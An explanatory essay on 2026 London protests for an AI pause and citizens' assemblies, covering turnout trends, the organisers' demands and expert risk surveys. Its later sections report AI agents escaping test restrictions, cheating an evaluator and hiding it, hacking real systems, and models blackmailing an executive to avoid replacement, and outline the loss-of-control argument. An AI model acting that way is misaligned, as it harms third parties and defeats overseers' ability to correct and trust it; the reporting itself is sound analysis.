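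Protests over data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are another possible rival. On 16 December 2025 about 200 people protested at the Michigan state Capitol against plans for new ones, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Anti-data center Capitol protest comes amid opposition to Lansing project*. AI was only part of their complaint. They also worried about the environment and rising electricity bills, according to Fox 47 News' *Data center opponents rally at Michigan Capitol amid statewide expansion concerns*. Route Fifty's *Frustrations with data center projects bubble over at Michigan Capitol* (2025) adds that they objected to secrecy about the projects, and that several speakers wanted to ban political donations from regulated monopolies such as power companies.

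*The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a similar gathering of nearly 200 Republicans and Democrats in Virginia. Both crowds were smaller than the one in London, so they don't affect its record even if they count as protests about AI.

### Do PauseAI UK's protests double every seven months?

In PauseAI's press release, Miller said "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last", but the protest in February 2025 was smaller than earlier ones, as he later acknowledged.

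In his review of the year, he makes the more careful claim that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has grown very roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months. If that continued, 300 marchers in February 2026 would become 600 by the end of September and 1,200 by the following spring.

A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the figures justified this, though the reader thought highly of Miller and wanted donors to keep funding the group. There were only a handful of figures, covering about two and a half years. Turnout had been about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and then surprisingly low in February 2025. The reader's biggest objection was that the figure for the 2026 march wasn't comparable with the others, because PauseAI had organised the earlier protests itself but shared the march with Pull the Plug. Miller had written that the two groups were represented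 in equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share about 150.

The turnout figure noticeably changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose 20 people came in November 2023, about where the reader's rough series starts. Growing to 300 over the 28 months to February 2026 takes 3.9 doublings, or one every 7.2 months, which is close to Miller's figure. Growing to 150 takes only 2.9 doublings, or one every 9.6 months.

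The recent figures depend even more on who is counting. If 60 people came to the mock trial in June 2025 and 300 to the march eight months later, attendance doubled every three and a half months. If the numbers were 75 and 150, it took eight months to double.

Miller replied that the reader's points were basically valid, and that he had not meant seven months as a precise figure. His main point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He called the February 2025 protest an anomaly, because he had been busy and had put far less work into it. He also thought 150 was a bit too low for PauseAI's share of the march, since PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both groups.

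The sign-ups are the best evidence for his claim, because they were for PauseAI alone. PauseAI's page for the June protest showed 100 people going, and its page for the march eventually reached 227. That growth over eight months is equivalent to doubling every 6.8 months, which is very close to the rate he claimed. This compares only two protests, though, and signing up on a website is easier than attending.

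The sign-ups also give a rough check on PauseAI's share of the crowd. In June, between 60 and 75 people came for every 100 who had signed up. At the same rate, 227 sign-ups would have brought between 136 and 170 people to King's Cross, which fits the reader's estimate of 150. Another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters had outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. That would leave PauseAI with only 75 people, which is no more than the highest estimate for June and hard to reconcile with 227 sign-ups.

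Miller explains the poor turnout in February 2025 by saying that attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising a protest. If so, some of the growth since then must have come from extra work. He began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK in about the spring of 2025, between the protest that drew 20 people and the one that drew several dozen. The June protest could also draw people from a conference, and a second organisation recruited for the march. A group can hire its first full-time organiser only once, so there's no particular reason to expect these gains to repeat every seven months.

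Miller argues that advances in AI should keep bringing in recruits because people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI. Miller pictures this as a bell curve, with a few people needing very little evidence, a few needing a great deal, and most somewhere in the middle. As AI improves, more people pass the point at which they start to worry.

The idea is plausible, but a bell curve does not by itself produce a constant doubling time. If the evidence builds up at a steady pace, each doubling in the number of worried people takes longer than the one before. For that number to keep doubling every seven months, the evidence would have to build up faster and faster. Miller thinks it will, because he expects AI's abilities to keep growing exponentially. Even then, people who are worried may not be willing to march.

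Turnout at a London march held after the review was above the trend. On 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people marched for a pause on AI, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced a little over 700.

### How long would it take to reach a million?

In one of the futures Miller sketches for PauseAI UK, its protests keep doubling every seven months until a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public. The group then calls a march in Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister agrees to start negotiating a worldwide pause.

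Through doubling alone, a crowd of 300 would reach a million after about 11.7 doublings. At seven months each, that would take 82 months, or nearly seven years, so the march would be in December 2032. The crowd would still be only about 307,000 after ten doublings, so most of the million would join in the final year.

The time needed to reach a million marchers depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting number. Starting with 150 marchers instead of 300 adds one doubling, or seven months. If attendance doubled every 9.6 months rather than every seven, growing from 300 to a million would take more than nine years.

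The LessWrong reader made a similar point using a nearer date, about February 2029, by which some forecasters expected AI to outperform the top human experts. Doubling every seven months would have produced a march of roughly 10,000 by then, so the disaster alone would have to multiply the crowd by about 100.

The reader then roughly estimated a 0.5% chance that the whole story would come true, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government would act on the protest.

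Miller objected that the last two numbers are not independent. A government that would normally ignore a protest is much more likely to listen after a disaster, so the last number should be the chance of action given that the disaster has happened. He thought that chance was fairly high. He put the chance of the disaster at about 30%, though he was very unsure. If "fairly high" means 50%, and the reader's 50% for continued doubling is kept, the result is 7.5%, or 15 times the reader's estimate. The calculation depends almost entirely on guesses about the disaster and the response to it, and past attendance is little help in estimating either.

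A million people would also be close to the largest political demonstration in British history. London Museum's *Stop the War 2003* puts the number who marched in London on 15 February 2003 against the coming Iraq war at between one and two million. The government did not do what they asked, and the invasion began the following month.

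## What did the organisers demand?

PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. Pull the Plug wanted the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out whatever the assemblies decided. A chief executive could meet PauseAI's demand with a one-sentence statement, without changing anything the company did, but meeting Pull the Plug's would require ministers to give up some of their power.

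### What is a pause in principle?

A pause in principle is a public statement by a company's head that the company would stop frontier development if every other developer verifiably did the same. Under the conditions on PauseAI's event page, all the other developers would have to pause at the same time, and independent auditors would have to monitor every company and country for compliance with an international treaty. Until both conditions were met, a company whose head had made the statement could continue frontier development.

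PauseAI called these statements the first step towards a global treaty. It did not describe the later steps, but the idea seems to be that companies defend their pace by pointing to their competitors. They could no longer do this if the heads of all the leading companies said they would stop together, and governments could start negotiating without expecting the industry to fight them. According to PauseAI's press release, PauseAI UK wants the pause to last until people know how to build powerful AI safely. Chief executives could meet the demand without agreeing to that, because it does not specify the length of the pause.

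The event page was inconsistent about who had to make the statement. PauseAI first asked for it from the heads of the top three companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI), but formally demanded it from the head of every AI company. Three statements are a realistic goal for a campaign, and PauseAI wrote that it already had one, from Demis Hassabis, with "two to go". An actual pause would also have to include Meta, whose office was on the route, and developers in China.

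Protesters in San Francisco made almost the same demand in July 2026. They marched from OpenAI to Anthropic under the name Stop the AI Race, and asked the head of every major laboratory to commit to pausing if all the others credibly did so. Sloan (2026) explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. He would not have joined a march with the vaguer message that AI is bad. The San Francisco demand is slightly stronger than PauseAI's, because committing to pause goes further than supporting a pause.

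### When would such a promise change anything?

A simple game with two developers, A and B, helps answer this. Each can pause or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are made up.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B both do best if both pause, because they avoid a disaster and neither falls behind. But if B races, A is better off racing too, since its payoff is 1 instead of 0. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do.

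If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than one half. If A thinks B has a 30% chance of pausing, A will race, even though both would rather stop. If a public promise from B raises that chance to 60%, A will pause. The promise works here because both developers already want to stop and only lack trust in each other.

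More developers make this harder. Suppose A has five rivals, and the pause fails if even one of them keeps racing. If A thinks each rival is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five will pause is only 33%, so A races. At 90% each, the chance is 59%, and A pauses.

Suppose there are again two developers, but racing while the other pauses is worth 5 instead of 3. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had paused. Promises alone can't solve this, because each developer would want to break its promise as soon as it believed the other's.

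This is why the auditors matter. Suppose they have a probability *q* of catching a developer that races in secret. If they catch it, the other developer starts racing too, and both get 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, on average. That is less than the 4 from pausing honestly if the auditors catch more than one cheat in four. But if a developer valued winning the race at 20 instead of 5, the auditors would have to catch more than 84% of cheats.

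Much of the disagreement about a pause is over which of these numbers is right. If you think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, winning the race is worth very little and a promise could be enough. If you think it would bring the winner enormous wealth or military power, racing is still worthwhile unless the auditors are very good.

### Objections to the demand

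One objection is that a chief executive can safely promise to pause if every other developer does, when there is little prospect of that happening. In the first table, A also gains if B pauses while A races, so even a developer that planned to race would have a reason to promise a pause. PauseAI had its own reason to distrust such promises, having accused Google DeepMind in 2025 of breaking the safety commitments it made in Seoul.

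PauseAI can reply that it isn't asking companies to trust each other's statements, since the treaty and the auditors are meant to make cheating difficult. The statements would mainly be useful to governments and campaigners. A company whose head had publicly welcomed a pause would be embarrassed to lobby against one, and its employees could hold it to that statement.

The auditors would have a difficult job, though. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity, so auditors could look for big data centres and check what they were running. A small team improving its methods on a modest number of chips would be much harder to find. Auditors would also have to distinguish a forbidden training run from the running of existing models for customers.

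Hassabis raised this problem when explaining why he had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He asked who would have monitored the pause, and objected that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world, including China, needed to.

He also thought that a long pause could make things worse. If the world stopped developing AI for ten years but chips kept improving, a clever young programmer might end up with the computing power of a data centre in a home garage. Many people could then do work that only a few large companies can do now, and do in full view. This objection is harder to answer than the others because it applies even if everyone keeps their word. A treaty could also restrict chips, or keep some limits in place after the pause, but PauseAI's demand does not mention either.

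People who think a pause will never happen most often point to rivals abroad. Hassabis told Axios (2025), during the Paris summit, that rules on AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that this was getting harder. He gave climate change as an example of how badly the world cooperates. PauseAI's conditions deal with part of this worry, because no company would have to stop while its Chinese competitors carried on. But governments would still have to negotiate an agreement, and the conditions don't make one more likely. In September 2026 the British government declined to back even a narrower limit, a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers supported (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

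### What did Hassabis actually say?

PauseAI counted Hassabis as a supporter because of an interview he gave to Emily Chang of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview, dates it to 20 January. Chang asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He answered, "I think so."

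This barely counts as support for a pause in principle. Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and his three-word reply did not commit Google to a treaty or to letting auditors in. The first-time protester, who wanted a global pause treaty, would have liked him to sound more committed.

PauseAI presented the answer as a win for its campaign, two years after it first called for a pause in principle. But Hassabis may not have changed his mind. His main complaint about the 2023 letter was that most developers would have ignored it, and Chang had asked him to assume that every developer would comply.

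He seems to have meant it. In the same week, he told Semafor that shortages of parts such as memory chips, along with less open research, were limiting how fast AI could advance. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He added that people still needed to think through other questions about the technology.

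### Altman, Amodei and the antitrust lawsuit

That left Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Like Hassabis, both had signed a statement warning that AI poses a severe risk to humanity, so PauseAI thought they should need only "a bit more pressure".

Amodei had already gone some way towards meeting the organisers' demand. He and Hassabis discussed the future of AI on stage at Davos, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum later used in a podcast. Asked whether humanity would get through the next few years without destroying itself, Amodei said people could address the risk "if we all work together". He also said that foreign rivals were the main obstacle to slowing down, because an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if the race were only between the two of them.

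Anthropic moved closer to PauseAI's demand a few months later. In a post that Sloan quoted in July, the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and safety research could catch up. It promised to work on ways for developers to check that others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using a slowdown to get ahead. If such checks existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

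Sloan thought the post had a few extra clauses but kept the spirit of the protesters' demand, which seems right. The post is more specific than Hassabis's answer and, unlike his, deals with verification. But "we expect" is weaker than a promise, slowing down is weaker than stopping, and the post came from the institute, not from Amodei.

By September 2026 both Altman and Amodei had publicly supported slowing AI development. On 18 September a group of paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other. Altman had said that work on safety did not have to wait for a waiver.

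Around the time of the London march, Real Media quoted Musk as saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, but that he couldn't.

The lawsuit points to a difficulty with PauseAI's demand. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, since customers usually end up paying more or getting less. If the leading companies privately agreed to stop building better models, they could look a lot like a cartel, even if they did it to prevent a disaster. Similar speeches by several executives do not prove that they have an agreement. But a conditional promise is closer to one than most speeches are, because each company tells its competitors that it will stop if they do.

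A treaty would largely remove the legal risk, because a company that stops work when the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. American law also generally allows companies to lobby together for new restrictions. The risk is greatest for companies that try to slow down together before governments have acted. Saying only that AI should slow down is safer, but it falls short of the promise PauseAI asked for, which was to support stopping if everyone else stopped.

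### How does a citizens' assembly work?

Pull the Plug did not want company heads to decide the future of AI at all. Its *About Us* page compares the members of a citizens' assembly to a jury of ordinary people who have heard from experts.

The organisers of an assembly first invite many people at random. From those who accept, they choose a smaller group that matches the population in age, gender, ethnicity and social class, and sometimes in place of residence, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Members then hear evidence, discuss it in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

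Most people drop out at the first stage. Before a four-day citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses from the national statistics office. It asked people for their views on AI and whether they would take part. Only 734 answered the questionnaire, and 24% of them were willing to take part, which is about 176 people, or 2.5% of those who got the letter.

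The organisers can correct for some of this. If too few young people volunteer, they can pick a larger share of those who do. They can't easily correct for the fact that people who give up four days to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours. An assembly of 100 people is also small enough that, even with perfect random selection, its vote could easily differ by ten percentage points from what the whole population would decide after hearing the same evidence.

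Assemblies are for finding out what people would think after learning about a subject. An opinion poll of 2,000 people would be more precise, but it would measure what they think before they have learned much. Assemblies are now well tested. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 have been held around the world.

Critics doubt that ordinary people should make these decisions. ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative Party supporters, published a complaint that politicians are handing difficult questions to people "with neither expertise nor mandate". It also asked who chooses the studies that members see, and what stops a few forceful people from dominating the rest. Another critic thought Pull the Plug's plan would probably be a disaster, because so much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops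 and nuclear power.

The usual answer is that assembly members, unlike most of the public, have days to study one subject and can question experts, and organisers often pay them for their time. A small British experiment supports this. In late 2023, 11 people chosen by lot followed and then reviewed the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the Bletchley Park summit. Connected by Data (2024) argues that they showed the public can understand AI quickly, even with no prior knowledge. Eleven people are too few to represent the country, but they are enough to cast doubt on the idea that the subject is too difficult. The complaint about who picks the evidence is harder to dismiss. It matters especially for AI because experts disagree about whether the biggest dangers are present or future ones.

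### What would "binding" mean?

Most assemblies only advise. In Ireland, which has used them more than most countries, a parliamentary committee considers the recommendations and reports to the government. The government can reject any of them, but it has to give reasons and set a timetable for those it accepts, according to the Institute for Government.

Pull the Plug wants more than this. The weakest version would be a promise by ministers to put every recommendation to a vote in Parliament, where MPs could still reject it. A stronger version would be an Act that required ministers to turn an assembly's decisions into regulations, though a later Parliament could repeal it. Somebody would also have to decide whether the government had done what the assembly asked, because assembly members usually write in general terms and officials draft the law.

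A British assembly could set rules for AI products sold in Britain, or for the police and schools that use them, but it could not stop OpenAI from training a model in the United States.

Transformer was sceptical about the idea, noting that climate and economic campaigners had often asked for assemblies with little success. The three best-known national assemblies on climate change had mixed results.

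Ireland's assembly discussed climate change over two weekends in 2017 and made 13 recommendations. A parliamentary committee took them up, and they influenced the government's 2019 climate plan and a stronger climate law in 2021. The government also raised the carbon tax, as most assembly members had wanted. It did not introduce a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, though 89% of the members had voted for one.

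France came closest to what Pull the Plug wants. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the proposals of a 150-member convention "without filter" to Parliament or a referendum, or to put them into effect directly. In June 2020 the members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three straight away, and ministers and Parliament weakened or dropped many others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but a 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

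The British assembly, Climate Assembly UK, had the least power. Six committees of MPs set it up, so the government had never promised to follow its advice. Its 108 members reported in September 2020. Two months later the government announced it would end the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, at the early end of the range the members had supported. Other groups had also been asking for this, so it is hard to say how much difference the assembly made. Four-fifths of its members also wanted taxes that rise the more often people fly, but the government did not introduce them.

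In all three countries, politicians tended to accept recommendations already close to their own policy and to resist expensive or unpopular ones. Pull the Plug could fairly say that this is why assemblies should be binding. But Macron made an unusually strong promise, and his government still changed the proposals.

### Has Britain held a citizens' assembly on AI?

Few people were asking for a citizens' assembly on AI before Pull the Plug began its campaign. A petition on Parliament's website called for a national assembly and for the government to be required to enact all its recommendations. The petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. A petition needs 10,000 to get a reply from the government.

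The idea gained some support from universities in 2026. After an event in Edinburgh that spring, a report recommended a citizens' assembly to give the public a say over AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The one-day event was a "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people with an interest in the subject, not a random sample of the public.

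By December, Pull the Plug was advertising a discussion of the results of what it called "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* says this assembly produced a "democratic people's mandate". The page does not name the assembly's organisers, explain how they chose the members or list the results, and readers would need all of this before accepting that description. The word "major" presumably excludes small exercises such as the 11-person panel of 2023. The page also does not say whether this was the assembly Pull the Plug had threatened to set up itself.

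Voters give MPs a mandate by electing them, and can remove them at the next election. Members of an assembly have no such authority unless Parliament gives it to them. Their recommendations can be good evidence of what an informed public would want, if the assembly's organisers select members fairly and give them balanced information.

Pull the Plug scheduled the discussion as a people's assembly at the end of its march on 5 December 2026. The objection to the Bloomsbury assembly was that a roomful of protesters represents nobody else. That objection is weaker against this plan, because people chosen by lot make the recommendations and the protesters discuss how to campaign for them.

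The demands of PauseAI and Pull the Plug could also be combined. The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to set the pace of frontier development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that such an assembly could slow AI down, but that slogans won't. A global assembly would avoid the problem that a British one has no power over American companies. But no world government exists to enforce its decisions, so the assembly would still depend on the kind of treaty that PauseAI wants.

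### Other demands

PauseAI also called on the British government to do more to protect people from AI, but did not ask for any particular law in its press release. Joseph Miller said only that he hoped ministers would not wait for a large-scale disaster before taking the subject seriously.

Some of the speakers and marchers were more specific. Real Media reported that Rachael Kent wanted the government to treat digital platforms as part of the country's information infrastructure. She also wanted regulators to have enough money to audit the companies' algorithms, and to impose serious penalties for harm. A musician called Andy told Transformer that he would like a kind of licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. He did not explain who would decide what was legitimate.

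Mad Youth Organise demanded a 4% "misery tax" on large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes. The tax would make some of the companies developing AI pay towards the harm that the campaign blames them for, but it would not slow AI development or give the public any control over it. It would be much easier to introduce than a global treaty or a binding assembly. The government could build on the 2% tax that Britain has charged since 2020 on the revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces.

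## What did marchers fear from advanced AI and its military use?

PauseAI wanted a worldwide pause because its leaders believe advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Some speakers also warned about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a person's approval. These weapons were one cause of that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### How could people lose control of AI?

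In its press release, PauseAI gave the conclusion of the argument but few of the steps. It quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, as saying that we are "on a trajectory towards a loss of control". The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed.
2. Engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals by hand. They train it by rewarding whatever scores well, so it may learn to pursue something other than what they wanted.
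3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains money, computers and influence. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. If the system were better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it could probably succeed.
5. People could not then undo the mistake, and the system might kill them because they were in its way.

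The placard "If you can't steer, don't race" was about the second step. Callum Burns-Curd, the computational intelligence graduate at the march, told Transformer that his main worry was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip example. In it, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into them, including people, because they are made of useful material and not because it hates them. Burns-Curd doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe, but was alarmed by how fast they were improving.

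Two people can find every step believable and still reach very different estimates of the chance of extinction, because small disagreements about each step compound. Suppose companies build superintelligence, and each of the other four steps is 80% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance of extinction is then 41%. If each step is 50% likely, the chance is 6%.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told MIT Technology Review that a catastrophe might not require superintelligence, because a much weaker system could cause one if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. This version of the argument is easier to accept because it skips the third and fourth steps, since the AI doesn't have to seize power if people hand it over. But it is a weaker case for a pause, because governments could instead keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

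Matilda da Rui, the deputy director, told the magazine that AI is the last problem people will face, because it will either solve all the others or leave nobody alive. That explains why she would put AI ahead of every other cause, but it leaves out the outcomes in between, such as AI that cures some diseases and also puts many people out of work. Much of the crowd came because of problems of that kind.

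### Do most experts put the risk at 10 to 50 percent?

PauseAI also quoted Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death, which is within the range he cited. He had made the same comparison ten days before the march, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026).

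The most widely cited survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey and, according to its *FAQ*, wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. The group assigned most questions at random, so different people answered different versions.

| What the survey asked for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
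|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that AI can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

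The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers, so the median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in answer to the first three questions, so even the most favourable wording barely produced a majority. Some of these respondents gave a chance above 50%, which is also outside Russell's range.

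PauseAI could object that Russell was talking about the risk *if* companies build superintelligence, which the first three questions don't assume. For example, a researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely overall, and that companies have a 50% chance of ever building superintelligence, would put the risk at 10% if they do build it (assuming that nothing weaker could cause extinction). But respondents had to assume very advanced AI in the fourth question, and only 38% of them gave a bad outcome a chance of 10% or more.

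The newest expert forecasts are also lower than Russell's range suggests. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if AI could match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Extinction is a worse outcome, so the median for extinction by 2100 should be no higher than 10%, and is probably lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that included a question on extinction, the median among 29 AI experts was 3% by 2100.

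Other recent surveys provide less evidence about the claim. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a researcher could favour that without thinking extinction is 10% likely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the first question in the table to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, but the models were trained on human writing, so this is hardly independent evidence.

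Russell's range matches the estimates of famous people in the field much better than those of researchers in general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Dario Amodei at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. Russell has been cautious about such numbers, telling PC Gamer in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* that he couldn't say where other people's widely quoted estimates came from.

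Miller went further in the same press release and said there was "scientific consensus" that superintelligence could have catastrophic consequences. In the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers, a majority but not a consensus, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. PauseAI could have made its case without claiming a consensus, since even a 5% chance is one in 20.

### How good are the surveys?

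Critics of the 2023 survey usually say that its questions encouraged gloomy answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" point of view. People who were already worried may also have been more willing to answer.

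AI Impacts has a good reply to the second point. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%. But this also means many answers were quick guesses, and AI Impacts itself says people should treat them as rough estimates.

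In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers an open question for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent disaster for humanity, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 9% named misinformation. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were at least as large as the risks.

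The survey was larger than AI Impacts', with 4,260 responses in the final analysis, but had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts this survey's rate at 4%, counting only the people whose answers the researchers used.

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. Both surveys came before the incidents and warnings of 2026, and nobody has published a survey since then that repeats AI Impacts' questions with a similar group.

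### What happened in 2026?

Several months after the march, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other people's computers. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how the agents communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

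Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is roughly one in 35,000 records, but each case affected an organisation that had not agreed to take part. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta had a similar incident.

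These cases support the second step of the argument, because the agents did things their developers didn't want. They also show that AI is now good enough at hacking to do real damage. They are much weaker evidence that AI would try to gain power for itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says that badly configured test environments let Anthropic's models get out. A model told to break into a practice network may simply have carried on into a real one. That would be a serious but fairly ordinary failure of control, and people did stop it. *Who Can Say No?* points out that this doesn't guarantee people could stop more capable agents.

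Earlier laboratory tests came closer to the third step. In June 2025 Anthropic reported testing 16 leading AI models as agents for made-up companies. In one test, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive backed down. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* notes that the researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to protect themselves, and that the people were also simulated. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

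Warnings from inside the industry also became much stronger in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says there is a real risk of AI advancing too fast for people to understand or control it. The signatories asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary, which is less than PauseAI wanted.

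In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

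Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worried that models, which are rewarded in training for high scores, are learning to cheat the scoring.

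These people have seen more of the newest models than almost anyone else, so their views deserve more weight than a quick answer to a survey. But they aren't a random sample, because people who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to go into safety research. Some critics also thought Hubinger's post was meant to advertise Anthropic's technology shortly before the company sold shares to the public. That is hard to reconcile with his admission that the company had no plan.

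### Why do some researchers reject the argument?

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known sceptics, says any figure for the risk of extinction from AI is a wild guess. According to Axios, he thinks AI is "a lot less likely" than nuclear war to destroy humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it. On that view, talk of extinction distracts from harm that regulators could reduce now.

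Many researchers used to doubt the first step. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AI with general abilities like a person's. This objection has since weakened. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. It also says academics dislike speculating because earlier researchers damaged the field's reputation by making big promises about AI and failing to keep them.

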